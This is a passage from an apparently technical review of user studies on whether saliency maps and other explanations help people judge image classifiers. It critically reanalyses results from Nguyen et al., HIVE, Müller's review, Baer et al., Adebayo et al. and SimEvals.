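Over all 450 ImageNet photographs, including the adversarial ones, people shown Grad-CAM heat maps were right 72.6% of the time, and people shown no explanation were right 72.4% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three kinds of heat map, even though one kind did not depend on the classifier. People shown nearest neighbours did best, at 76.1%, significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM. On dog images, people were significantly less accurate with either nearest neighbours or Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation,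 while Grad-CAM made no significant difference.

### What the weighting does

On ImageNet, weighting increases Grad-CAM's lead over no explanation from less than one percentage point to four. Easy photographs with correct labels make up about two thirds of the weighted total, and people with Grad-CAM accepted 98% of those labels (99 of 101), compared with 92% (95 of 103) for people without an explanation. That difference accounts for nearly all of the four points, but it is based on very few decisions.

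The effect on dogs is larger. Nearest neighbours move from second-worst to best, because people who saw them accepted 97% of the easy right labels, compared with 87% for people without an explanation. But the people who saw nearest neighbours also accepted more of the wrong labels. The next table covers the unaltered dog photographs in equal numbers. Sensitivity ($d'$) is calculated from the two acceptance rates and is zero for someone who can't tell right labels from wrong ones.

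| Shown besides the confidence score | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.1% | 58.3% | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.9% | 60.5% | 0.50 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 79.0% | 67.5% | 0.35 |
| Eye-catching object | 71.2% | 53.8% | 0.46 |
| Nearest neighbours | 79.6% | 67.0% | 0.39 |

Sensitivity, the ability to tell right labels from wrong ones, is poor in every group, and no explanation clearly improves it. The groups differ most in how readily people agree with the classifier. As in the invented signal-detection example, agreeing more readily raises accuracy when most labels are right (the weighted figures) and lowers it when most are wrong (the experiment itself).

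Nguyen and colleagues also compared people's accuracy with that of the classifier alone, using a rule that accepts a label whenever the confidence reaches a fixed threshold. The best threshold gave 80.8% accuracy on ImageNet and 81.1% on dogs. They conclude that people and the classifier together did better than the classifier alone on ImageNet, but that on dogs the maps made the team do worse than the classifier alone.

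The comparison isn't quite fair to the classifier. The rule's accuracy covers all the photographs, but the weighted figures for people leave out those with a confidence of 30 to 40% or 60 to 80%, which make up about a fifth of the total and on which the rule does relatively badly. The rule's published accuracy at each threshold implies that it would be right about 85% of the time on the remaining photographs in both collections. On ImageNet, people without an explanation then only match the rule, and people with Grad-CAM beat it by four points instead of eight. On dogs, even people shown nearest neighbours are less accurate than the rule.

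On dogs, people with Grad-CAM did worse than the rule, but people with no map did even worse, so this result doesn't show that the maps hurt. On ordinary dog photographs, people did worse mainly because lay people overruled a classifier that was better at identifying breeds than they were. In the no-explanation group, people were right 61.9% of the time on breeds they said they knew and 61.6% on the others.

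The 11 researchers judged ImageNet photographs. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used nearest neighbours were right 76.7%. Nguyen and colleagues call nearest neighbours significantly more useful to experts, but a standard t-test on these averages gives a p-value of about 0.09. No expert group worked without an explanation, so the result doesn't show whether Grad-CAM raised or lowered the experts' accuracy.

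### Localisation scores on correct answers

The study is best known for a different result. Nguyen and colleagues computed three localisation scores for the Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation maps and correlated them, photograph by photograph, with people's accuracy:

- The pointing game checks whether the map's highest point lies inside a box that people drew around the object.
- Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that the map and the box share by the area they cover together.
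- Weakly supervised localisation draws a box around the highlighted area and counts it as correct if its IoU with the human box exceeds 0.5.

For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. For Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets of images, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these scores don't necessarily reflect how well a map helps people make correct decisions.

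That conclusion is fair for localisation scores, which mainly measure plausibility. Nguyen and colleagues list deletion among the measures researchers use in place of user studies, but they did not run it or any other masking test, so their result gives no direct evidence on whether masking tests predict what helps people.

The correlations also cover only the 150 photographs in each collection that the classifier got right, because the boxes mark the true class and a wrong label has no matching box. On these photographs, people are accurate only if they accept the label. The correlations therefore show whether people accept correct labels more readily when the map falls on the object, but not whether a well-placed map helps them catch mistakes, which is the main reason to check a classifier's answers.

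Low correlations were likely because the accuracy figures were noisy and varied little. Only about two people saw each combination of photograph and explanation, so a photograph's accuracy was usually 0, 50 or 100%, and most people accepted most of the right labels. Even a useful score might therefore correlate weakly with accuracy. With 150 photographs, the two highest correlations for Grad-CAM on ImageNet are each unlikely to be due to chance when considered alone.

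Later work often cites the study for broader claims than it tested. For instance, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) cites it as finding that automatic metrics correlate poorly with human performance, without limiting this to localisation.

### HIVE and the appeal of wrong answers

Kim and colleagues used HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations) to compare four kinds of explanation in 19 experiments with 50 people each. Only Grad-CAM produces saliency maps for an ordinary classifier. The other three belong to classifiers designed to be interpretable, which build their answers from small patches or from comparisons with training images.

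In the agreement task, participants saw one answer with its explanation and said how confident they were that the answer was right. In the distinction task, they saw four possible answers for the same photograph, each with its own map, and picked the correct one. Kim and colleagues hid the class names in both tasks so that participants would have to use the maps instead of what they knew about birds or household objects. In a variant of the distinction task, participants picked the answer they thought the classifier had chosen.

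| Grad-CAM | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement: right answers believed | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Agreement: wrong answers believed | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| Found the correct answer, classifier right | 71.2% | 51.2% |
| Found the correct answer, classifier wrong | 26.4% | 30.0% |
| Found the classifier's choice, classifier right | 69.2% | 48.0% |
| Found the classifier's choice, classifier wrong | 53.6% | 35.6% |

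Guessing would be correct 25% of the time in the last four rows. When the classifier was wrong about a bird, people could identify its choice more than half the time but found the true species about as often as by guessing. Apparently, people could tell from the maps which answer the classifier favoured and assumed it was correct, which works well as long as the classifier is right.

Kim and colleagues attribute participants' belief in wrong answers to confirmation bias and warn that explanations create trust even when the answer is incorrect. The experiments don't establish that the maps caused the belief, because no group did the task without them. Kim and colleagues had a good reason to omit such a group, since participants without maps or class names would have had no information to base an answer on. But people may believe a classifier by default. In the dog experiment by Nguyen and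 colleagues, people with no explanation accepted 58% of the wrong labels on unaltered photographs.

HIVE hides the class names, so it can't measure how much maps would help someone who knows what the answer is. It is a good test of whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones using the maps alone, and with Grad-CAM's maps they mostly can't.

Participants liked having explanations, even though the explanations rarely exposed a mistake. Kim and colleagues asked how accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be before people preferred it to the one they had used. On average across all 19 experiments, people wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds for study, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones, such as driving.

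Kim and colleagues also compared the Grad-CAM results with three localisation scores and found almost no relation between the scores and people's confidence or choices. One of the scores was the energy pointing game, which was associated with better estimates of accuracy in the study by Kares and colleagues. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues used masking tests.

### What 47 comparisons found

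Müller has the broadest review of such experiments. Of the 47 studies in the review that compared maps with a condition without them, 26 (55.3%) found at least one benefit, 33 (70.2%) at least one null effect and 14 (29.8%) at least one harmful effect. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a study can count in more than one group.

A study can count twice when its results are mixed. In a study of diabetic eye disease by Sayres and colleagues (2019), maps from Integrated Gradients made doctors faster but did not raise their accuracy overall. Their accuracy rose for patients with the disease and fell for those without it. A study can also count twice because maps helped with the classifier's wrong answers and made no difference to its right ones, or because one attribution method worked and another failed.

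The 55.3% figure counts a study with one favourable result among several conditions the same as a study in which maps helped throughout, and it ignores the size of the effect, so it is not the chance that a saliency map will help. A null effect also does not show that maps are useless, because many of the experiments were too small to detect a modest benefit.

Müller's list of individual results is more informative. It shows effects for 49 studies, compared with 47 in the text. Nine of the 49 found only benefits and 12 found only null effects. Some of the benefits come from weak comparisons. Müller records a benefit for all four HIVE experiments on the list, although they compared people's performance only with chance.

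### Questions about the classifier and questions about the image

Of the nine studies that found only benefits, six asked people about the classifier, for example which parts of the image affected its answer or whether it relied on an artefact. The other three asked people to classify images. Two used maps to teach people new categories, and the third was the guessing game by Lu and colleagues, which compared maps with a random order of pixels.

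Maps were most consistently useful for finding a classifier's faults, as in the husky and wolf experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues and by Colin and colleagues. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues (2020 and 2022), participants decided whether they would recommend a classifier for sale. People with maps were more likely to recommend a classifier that worked normally and less likely to recommend one that had learned a false cue, such as a background, though they didn't fully reject it. Maps helped much less when the training data were wrongly labelled or the weights were randomised, and participants then mostly judged the classifier by its answers.

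People tend to assume that images they find easy are easy for the classifier too, and saliency maps may also correct this assumption. In two studies by Yang and colleagues (2021 and 2022), maps helped people predict that the classifier would fail on images they found easy. But understanding why it fails is harder. Shen and Huang (2020) told participants that a classifier had made a mistake and asked them to guess which wrong label it had given. Participants with maps guessed less accurately than those without.

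Müller found no convincing evidence that maps help people classify images, whether the images were easy or hard. Chu and colleagues (2020) asked people to estimate age from photographs of faces. Maps made no difference, probably because everyone already knows to look at the wrinkles and the hard part is translating them into an age. In Richard and colleagues' (2023) study of underwater mines, experts who saw maps of sonar images were no more accurate and took longer.

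The main exception is learning. Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) used maps as feedback while teaching people to recognise butterflies, eye diseases and Chinese characters, and people trained with the maps did better on a later test. A beginner may not know which part of the wing to compare, and a map can show them. The results in chess were more mixed. Puri and colleagues (2019) showed experienced players maps of the pieces that influenced a chess program's choice of move. One method helped the players choose better moves, but two others led them to choose worse ones because the maps marked too few or too many squares.

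The two kinds of task also differ in when maps help. In tasks about the classifier, maps helped mostly when its answer was wrong, while in tasks about the image they helped only when its answer was right. According to Müller, tasks about the classifier require people to notice a fault, which a map on the wrong part of the image can reveal. Tasks about the image require people to find the evidence in it, which a map can show them only if the classifier found it.

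This contrast is useful but less certain than it sounds, because the two groups are hard to tell apart. Müller puts the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues in one group and HIVE's agreement task in the other, although the tasks are very similar. Few studies gave the same people both kinds of task, so differences in images, classifiers and participants could explain part of the contrast.

### Doctors and medical scans

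Medical studies are the most important evidence on whether saliency maps improve decisions, and their results are mostly disappointing. Jin and colleagues (2024) found that maps did not make experts more accurate at grading gliomas, a type of brain tumour. Knapič and colleagues (2021) found no improvement when people looked for bleeding in medical images.

In a study of breast cancer diagnosis by Jungmann and colleagues (2023), maps alone did not improve radiologists' accuracy, but maps shown with the classifier's answers and confidence scores did. A hospital might reasonably adopt the combination, but the result is not evidence that the maps helped, because the answers and scores could have produced the improvement by themselves. Müller excluded several studies of target detection, a task for which maps should be well suited, because those studies could not separate the effect of the maps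 from the effect of the classifier's output.

Haag (2025) found the same difficulty in a meta-analysis of all kinds of classification tasks, not just those with images. People did better with support from an AI that gave explanations, but the explanations were not the decisive cause. The risk of bias in the studies also affected the results.

The eye-disease study by Sayres and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of a saliency map. With the maps, doctors did better on diseased eyes and worse on healthy ones, as one would expect if the maps simply made them more willing to diagnose disease. A highlighted spot on a healthy retina suggests that something is wrong there. Most people in a screening programme are healthy, so even a small shift of this kind could produce many false alarms.

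How the map is drawn may matter for doctors too. Famiglini and colleagues (2024) varied the maps that radiologists used to diagnose bone fractures. More experienced radiologists did better with finely detailed maps than with coarse maps. Less experienced radiologists did better with an ordinary heat map than with one that used red or blue to show whether the classifier had found a fracture. Differences that appear in only one group of participants can easily be due to chance, so these results should be repeated before anyone uses them to design software.

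### Agreement that follows the map

Several studies in Müller's review found that maps increased people's agreement with a classifier without making their decisions more accurate. Maehigashi and colleagues (2023) found that well-placed maps led people to agree more, whether the classifier was right or wrong. In a study by Cau and colleagues (2023), maps made people agree more often with the classifier's low-confidence answers and less often with its high-confidence ones, the opposite of what a sensible user would do.

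The dog photographs suggest why people may accept wrong labels when they see a saliency map. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation often highlighted the dog's whole face, including when the classifier named the wrong breed. A person would look at the face too, so the map seems to support the answer, even though it would look much the same for a malamute and an Eskimo dog. The same problem occurred with adversarial photographs, where people shown Extremal Perturbation maps wrongly accepted about 41% of the labels, compared with about 32% for people shown no explanation.

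The map of the eye-catching object had the opposite effect. It covered the dog's entire body or sometimes something irrelevant, and people who saw it rejected more labels, both right and wrong. They were the most accurate group on the classifier's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues think the map's poor quality made people distrust the classifier's answer. A study that tested only wrong labels would make this group look the best at catching errors, although its map contained no information about the classifier.

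Seeing a map therefore doesn't always make people agree with the classifier more. They seem to agree more when the map looks convincing, but when two classes share the same features, how the map looks is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Maps can also cause people to miss things. The chess players tended to overlook important pieces that the map hadn't marked.

### Fourteen studies that also computed scores

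Müller's review counts 14 studies that compared people's performance with computed measures. Müller cites six publications for the claim that the two typically diverge. Those publications contain 14 of the review's 68 studies, so these are probably the same 14. Since they come from only six publications, they are far from being 14 independent findings.

Half of these experiments come from Kim and colleagues and from Nguyen and colleagues, who used only localisation scores. The other seven compared people with measures based on the classifier's output, but their results were mixed. The classifier that Biessmann and Refiano used could hardly do its task. Lu and colleagues found similar rankings for people and the classifier when both saw the top-ranked pixels. Müller lists the two experiments with lighthouses, offices and deserts as only partly diverging. The review's main evidence that masking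 tests fail to predict what helps people is therefore the three experiments by Colin and colleagues, each with six attribution methods.

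## Whether a more accurate map helps people understand

Those three experiments gave no sign that methods with better masking scores help people more. This doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy doesn't matter to people, because a saliency map helps only if it reflects what the classifier relied on and its reader interprets it correctly. Baer and colleagues build their 2026 study, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, around this distinction. They point out that many studies test whether maps reflect the classifier, but whether accurate maps improve human understanding is largely untested.

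On this view, neither kind of test can replace the other. A masking test evaluates only the map. An experiment with people tests both the map and how people read it, so when they do badly, it doesn't show which was at fault. Suppose the classifier that relied on snow calls a husky a wolf, and participants have to predict its answer. The experiment records the same wrong prediction, "husky", whether a participant misreads an accurate map that highlights the snow or is misled by an inaccurate one that highlights the muzzle.

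A simple model shows when accuracy pays off. Let $r$ be the share of maps that mark what the classifier used, $s$ how often people predict correctly with such a map, and $g$ how often they do so with a map that marks something else. Then their overall accuracy is

$$P = rs + (1-r)g = g + r(s-g)$$

The model doesn't account for maps that are partly right, as real maps often are. In the model, better maps help only in proportion to $s-g$. This difference is close to zero if people can't use even an accurate map, or if they do well whatever the map shows, for example because they recognise the animal and the classifier is usually right. Either could explain why an experiment finds no benefit from accuracy.

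### What a comparison of six methods can show

Colin et al. and Kares et al. compared existing attribution methods, whose maps differ in appearance as well as in faithfulness. Suppose that every extra 0.1 of faithfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, raises people's accuracy by five percentage points, and that scattered dots like those of Integrated Gradients lower it by ten points compared with a blob like Grad-CAM's. People would then be equally accurate with a map of dots that has a faithfulness of 0.8 and a blob that has 0.6. A researcher who compared the two would see no effect of faithfulness, although the effect in this example is large.

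The number of methods is also a problem. However many people take part, a correlation across methods has only as many data points as there are methods. With three methods, even a perfect match can't be significant at the 5% level, because it happens by chance one time in six. Six methods have 720 possible orders. Spearman's rank correlation for $n$ methods is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \text{which for } n=6 \text{ is } 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{35}$$

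where $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking makes $\sum d^2$ equal to 2. Only 12 of the 720 orders have a sum of 4 or less, and another 12 are equally close to the exact reverse, so a random order falls into one of these groups 3.3% of the time. Allowing a sum of 6 would raise this to 5.8%. The correlation therefore has to reach $1-4/35$, or about 0.89, to be significant at 5%. A correlation of 0.83, which most people would call strong, is not enough.

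Finding no correlation is just as uninformative. If the Pearson correlation across six methods is zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.81 to 0.81. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6, a researcher would need about 20 methods. Repeating the experiment with new images, as Colin and colleagues did, helps less than it seems to, because the same six methods still produce the same blobs and dots.

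The methods may also be too similar in faithfulness to produce a detectable difference in people's answers. Suppose people are right 70% of the time with an accurate map and 50% with an inaccurate one. A method whose maps are accurate ten percentage points more often would then raise people's accuracy by only two points. When planning their study, Baer and colleagues assumed that individual scores have a standard deviation of 17.3 points. With that much variation, a researcher would need nearly 1,200 people per method for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. Colin and colleagues had about 30 per condition in each situation. The weak correlations that Nguyen and colleagues found don't resolve the question, since they concern only localisation scores.

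### Setting the accuracy of the map

A better design keeps the look of the maps constant and changes only their accuracy. Baer and colleagues cite three experiments that came close to this. Morrison and colleagues gave people who were classifying birds either correct or deliberately wrong explanations, and the wrong ones made people less accurate, especially non-experts. Spitzer and colleagues found similar harm from wrong written explanations of architectural styles, as did Cabitza and colleagues with logic puzzles. But attribution methods differ in accuracy by degrees, and these experiments compared only correct explanations with plainly wrong ones. They also measured how well people did the task with an AI's help, which depends on trust as well as understanding.

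Baer and colleagues recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree and gave each of them maps at one of four levels of correctness. Participants saw a jagged curve of 200 points with a heat map over it and predicted whether an AI would assign the curve to class A or class B. A stretch of 30 points somewhere in the curve had an added peak for class A or an added valley for class B. The rest was a random walk, which produces peaks and valleys of similar size by chance, so participants needed the heat map to find the right stretch and then had to work out the class themselves.

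Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. They had a heat map for every curve, whereas participants in Colin and colleagues' experiments had none during the test.

At the 100% level, Baer and colleagues centred the heat map on the added peak or valley. At the other levels, they shifted it left or right at random, so that it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct stretch and some of the curve next to it. They added the same kind of noise and smoothing at every level to make the maps look alike. After the test, they asked participants what pattern the AI had used.

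| Correctness of the map | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Participants scored significantly lower with maps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct maps, by 14.6 and 16.5 percentage points respectively. This is good evidence that a map's accuracy can matter to people. The comparison between 85% and 100% correct maps was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a 14.8-point loss to a 1.7-point gain for the 85% group. Scores in the 100% group varied much more than Baer and colleagues had assumed, which made a modest difference harder to detect. This is unfortunate, because they think differences of this size between real attribution methods are plausible.

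Participants' accuracy hardly fell when the map's accuracy dropped from 70% to 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a loss of ten points or more. They take this as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors in the map change little. But guessing gives 50%, so participants who were already at 54.4% could fall only 4.4 points before reaching chance. The results fit a steady decline that stops at chance equally well.

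The maps quickly became less useful as they became less correct. At the 70% level, a map still covered most of the peak, but people did little better than guessing. This is probably because a shifted map shows one side of the peak and part of the neighbouring curve, which together can look like a rise or a fall. Baer and colleagues note that the less correct maps partly highlighted trends, which were unrelated to the AI's answer.

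### Failing with a perfect map

In the group with fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many of the others stayed near chance, so few scored near the average of 69%. An accurate map was enough for some people to learn the rule but barely helped others. Less accurate maps mainly reduced the number of people who did well, and nobody scored above 75% with maps that were 70% or 55% accurate.

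Even the people who did well didn't always have a correct idea of the rule. Of these 23 people, 12 said that the AI looked for peaks and valleys, nine named something else, and two reported no pattern. Some of them may have learned a rule that they couldn't put into words. Across all four groups, another 23 people described only the heat map and no feature of the curve, for instance by saying that the AI focused on the hot areas. They apparently took the highlighting for the explanation and never examined the curve underneath.

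People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40% of the 70% group and 37% of the 55% group, whose members were mostly guessing. Ratings correlated with performance only among people with fully correct maps, and only modestly (0.28 to 0.43).

The study had no group without maps, so it can't show whether a map at the 70% level is useless or is worse than no map, by drawing attention to the wrong part of the curve.

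### What curves leave open about images

Baer and colleagues used curves instead of images because people can recognise what is in an image and may succeed despite a bad map. In the model above, they wanted $g$ to be no better than guessing. They chose each curve's class when they generated it and presented the class to participants as an AI's answer. They did not use a real classifier because nobody knows exactly what one relied on, so nobody could make a map of it that was exactly 85% correct.

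This control also means that the percentages don't carry over to photographs. If a map partly misses a dog's face, most people can still tell that the face mattered, because they can see the whole dog and know where its face ends. Small errors may therefore do less harm in photographs than in the experiment, but they could do just as much where the evidence is small and unfamiliar, such as the veins of a leaf or a spot on a scan.

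Baer and colleagues only moved the highlighted region, but real attribution methods also make other kinds of error. They scatter importance over many pixels, leave out part of the evidence or highlight edges that the classifier ignored. Baer and colleagues also measured correctness as overlap with a known region, so a deletion score of 0.12 or 0.14 cannot be converted to their scale.

The simulated AI was also always right, so an accurate map gave participants correct information about the task as well as about the AI. If a classifier relies on snow to recognise wolves, an accurate map shows what the classifier uses but not what distinguishes a wolf, and a viewer who knows what a wolf looks like may find the map hard to believe. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, which would show whether people notice flawed reasoning when a map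 reveals it.

### Picture or caption

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested people on images for which the researchers had a good idea of what the network used. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption written in the picture. The caption always matched the picture for one network, while for the others a random word replaced the correct caption with a set probability. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures without captions. If a network still recognised cabs, they concluded that it had relied more on the picture than on the caption.

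Fifty crowd workers saw maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad for two of the networks, one trained with captions that were always right and the other with captions that were always random. In each of six tasks, a worker saw four images with their maps and rated on ten-point scales how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The workers identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

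With about 300 judgements in all, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points, so the maps can't have helped much. For cabs, the network trained with correct captions relied on the picture, but people thought the caption mattered more. Whenever people got the right answer from one method's maps, they failed to get it from the other's.

People who say that saliency maps mislead often have this kind of result in mind, but it doesn't show what went wrong. Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad may have wrongly marked the letters, which have sharp, high-contrast edges. Or the maps may have been accurate but hard to read. If a caption is small and bright while the picture is large and dim, a viewer has to decide whether brightness or total area counts, and nothing in a heat map settles that. The researchers compared people's ratings directly with the network's behaviour, without checking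 whether the maps were accurate. Their standard of truth was also approximate, as they acknowledge, because a network that recognises cabs without captions may still use the captions when they are there.

The paper mainly introduces TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a user-chosen concept, such as "striped", affects a class. TCAV's scores closely matched the results of the tests on pictures without captions. But no participants had to interpret the scores, so the comparison with saliency maps is uneven.

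### One map, three drawings

How people weigh brightness against area depends on how the map is drawn. Zhao and colleagues divide reading a map into three steps. A person picks out the object's features and the regions the map marks, judges whether the two match, and then decides what the classifier will do. Their experiment with heat maps, contour lines and masks tested the matching step. They used maps that overlapped poorly with the object, because people would agree about clear cases however the map was drawn.

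As the overlap improved, people accepted more of the nine versions of each map, but the increase depended on how the map was drawn. For every extra 0.1 of overlap (measured as intersection over union), they accepted about 0.9 more contour versions, 0.8 more heat maps and 0.4 more masks. Heat maps and contours show which regions matter less, so viewers can discount them, whereas a mask gives every visible region the same weight. When maps extended well beyond the object, people accepted an average of 4.2 of the nine contour versions, 3.9 of the heat maps and 2.6 of the masks.

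The comparison between contours and masks is cleaner than comparisons with the heat maps because the nine versions of each used the same range of cut-offs. The heat maps varied in two settings at once, so their nine versions may have been more or less alike for reasons unrelated to perception.

A map that seems to fit the object can still lead a viewer to predict the classifier's answer incorrectly. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a viewer sees a map that covers a beagle reasonably well and expects the answer "beagle", but the classifier answers "grass". Drawing the map as a heat map would probably lead more people to make this mistake, since it makes them more tolerant of highlighting that spills onto the lawn. It would not change the map's faithfulness.

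### Going by the label

Even people who can read a saliency map may not rely on it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the classifier's labels and saliency maps, and rated how ready the classifier was for sale on a scale from 1 to 5.

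The experiment compared a sound classifier with three faulty conditions. In the faulty conditions, the classifier had learned from random labels, had lost the weights of its last layer, or was sound but had to label dog breeds it had never learned. Participants rejected the classifier in all three, mainly because of its wrong labels. Ignoring the saliency map was sensible, because a wrong label, such as "Saint Bernard" for a pug, was enough to show that something was wrong. The result is still sometimes cited as a failure of saliency maps.

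The more revealing condition used a classifier trained on photographs of each breed against its own background, such as beagles in a canyon and Great Pyrenees in snow. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so participants would have had little reason to be suspicious of the classifier's labels. The table shows the average ratings.

| Map | Sound classifier | Classifier trained on matching backgrounds |
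|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People preferred the sound classifier when they saw maps from the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, but not when they saw maps from Integrated Gradients. Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps of another faulty network with an ideal map that marked only the background. Similarity to the ideal map was 0.70 for Integrated Gradients, 0.62 for the plain gradient and 0.63 for SmoothGrad. By that measure, Integrated Gradients maps were at least as accurate as the others, even though they didn't lead people to prefer the sound classifier. The comparison is only suggestive because the similarity scores come from a network that distinguished birds from dogs, not the classifier that participants judged.

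The study also had no group without maps. The backgrounds were conspicuous, and some participants may have become suspicious just from seeing several dogs of one breed in the same canyon. But most of those who judged this classifier said the map had not highlighted the part they expected, so they had at least looked at the map.

### Being told what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) later added the missing control group in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and warned only one of two groups that the classifier might rely on false cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a ranking of influential training images, or only the classifier's answers. The table leaves out the ranking, for which every median was 3.

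| Median rating, 1 to 5 | Not warned: sound | Not warned: faulty | Warned: sound | Warned: faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The researchers conclude that SmoothGrad is ineffective because people who used it didn't reject the faulty classifier, even after a warning. Whether people reject a faulty classifier is the right standard for a hospital deciding whether to install one. But the maps seem to have made people doubt the faulty classifier, though not enough to reject it. In the table, people who saw only the answers rated it at least as highly as the sound one, whereas people with maps rated it one point lower than the sound one, with or without a warning. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores gave the faulty classifier a median rating below the middle of the scale.

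The maps may not have justified any stronger reaction. Adebayo and colleagues added a small text tag to photographs of dogs and compared SmoothGrad's maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The similarity was 0.76 for classifiers that relied on the tag and 0.73 for classifiers that didn't. For the plain gradient, the similarity was higher for classifiers that ignored the tag (0.76) than for those that relied on it (0.71). A person who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether the classifier used it. If the participants' maps were like these, their indecision was reasonable, and the problem was that the maps didn't reliably show what the classifier used.

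Some false cues are even harder to detect. When the cue was a blurred background in X-rays of hands, the similarity between SmoothGrad's maps and the ideal map was only 0.20, even for classifiers that relied on the blur. But some explanations may be effective, according to the subtitle of *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, which proposes a score for how well explanations reveal false cues that nobody suspected. A good score would mean that the explanations contain the necessary information, but only an experiment with people would show whether they notice it.

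For visible cues, Adebayo and colleagues advise users to start with a suspected cue, choose images that contain it, and make maps for the class it is tied to. Their own false alarms suggest that someone who suspects a hospital tag should also make maps of the same X-rays with a classifier known to ignore the tag. If both sets of maps highlight the tag, the highlighting is little evidence that the first classifier relies on it.

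## Whether a computation can stand in for participants

Running a separate experiment with people for every new classifier, false cue and way of drawing a map would be too expensive. Some researchers therefore try to compute how useful a map would be to people. They have trained algorithms to do the participant's task, modelled how a person reads a map, and built masking tests around the questions users ask. The case for each method depends on how well it predicts what real people do.

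### An algorithm that takes the test

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, call their procedure SimEvals. A researcher first decides what participants would see, such as a data point with its explanation, and what they would have to answer. The rest takes three steps:

1. Generate many examples of what participants would see, each paired with the right answer.
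2. Train an algorithm to predict the answer, using a separate algorithm for each explanation method and one for no explanation.
3. Measure each algorithm's accuracy on new examples.

If an algorithm does much better with an explanation than without it, the explanation contains information that the task requires.

Chen and colleagues compared the algorithms with people on three tasks. The first was forward simulation, for which Hase and Bansal had published human results in 2020. In the second, participants said whether a model's output would rise if one of its inputs rose. In the third, they judged whether a model had learned from faulty data, in which an average had replaced some people's ages. For each of the last two tasks, Chen and colleagues recruited 80 crowd workers, 20 for each kind of information. The workers practised on 15 examples with feedback and answered another 15 without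 it.

The table shows the algorithms' accuracy with the most training examples or, for the faulty data, with the most data points per example. The Anchors method explains an answer with a rule, and a GAM is a model simple enough to display directly.

| Task | Information | Algorithm | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
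| Would the output rise? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Were the data faulty? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's answers only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The algorithms reproduced the large differences found with participants, including that LIME was by far the best explanation for the second task and of little use for the third. A single score for LIME's quality could not have matched both findings.

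The small differences between explanations did not carry over from the algorithms to people. In the second task, the algorithms did best with SHAP, then GAM, then no explanation, while people's averages were in the opposite order. The differences in people's averages weren't significant, and Chen and colleagues warn against relying on small gaps. But people with SHAP did worse than chance, with a confidence interval for their accuracy of about 35% to 48%. They may have assumed that raising an input with a positive score would raise the output, which isn't always true. Training on the right answers would soon correct that assumption in an algorithm. This interpretation is uncertain, since people who saw only the model's answers in the third task also scored below 50%.

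The algorithms measure the information in an explanation, which is little evidence of whether a person can extract it. This limitation matters more for saliency maps than for the tables and simple synthetic data that Chen and colleagues used. A network receives the exact value of every pixel in a map, and it may use the thousands of dots from Integrated Gradients as easily as a Grad-CAM blob. People averaged only 69% even with the fully correct maps of Baer and colleagues, whereas a well-trained algorithm would probably have approached 100%.

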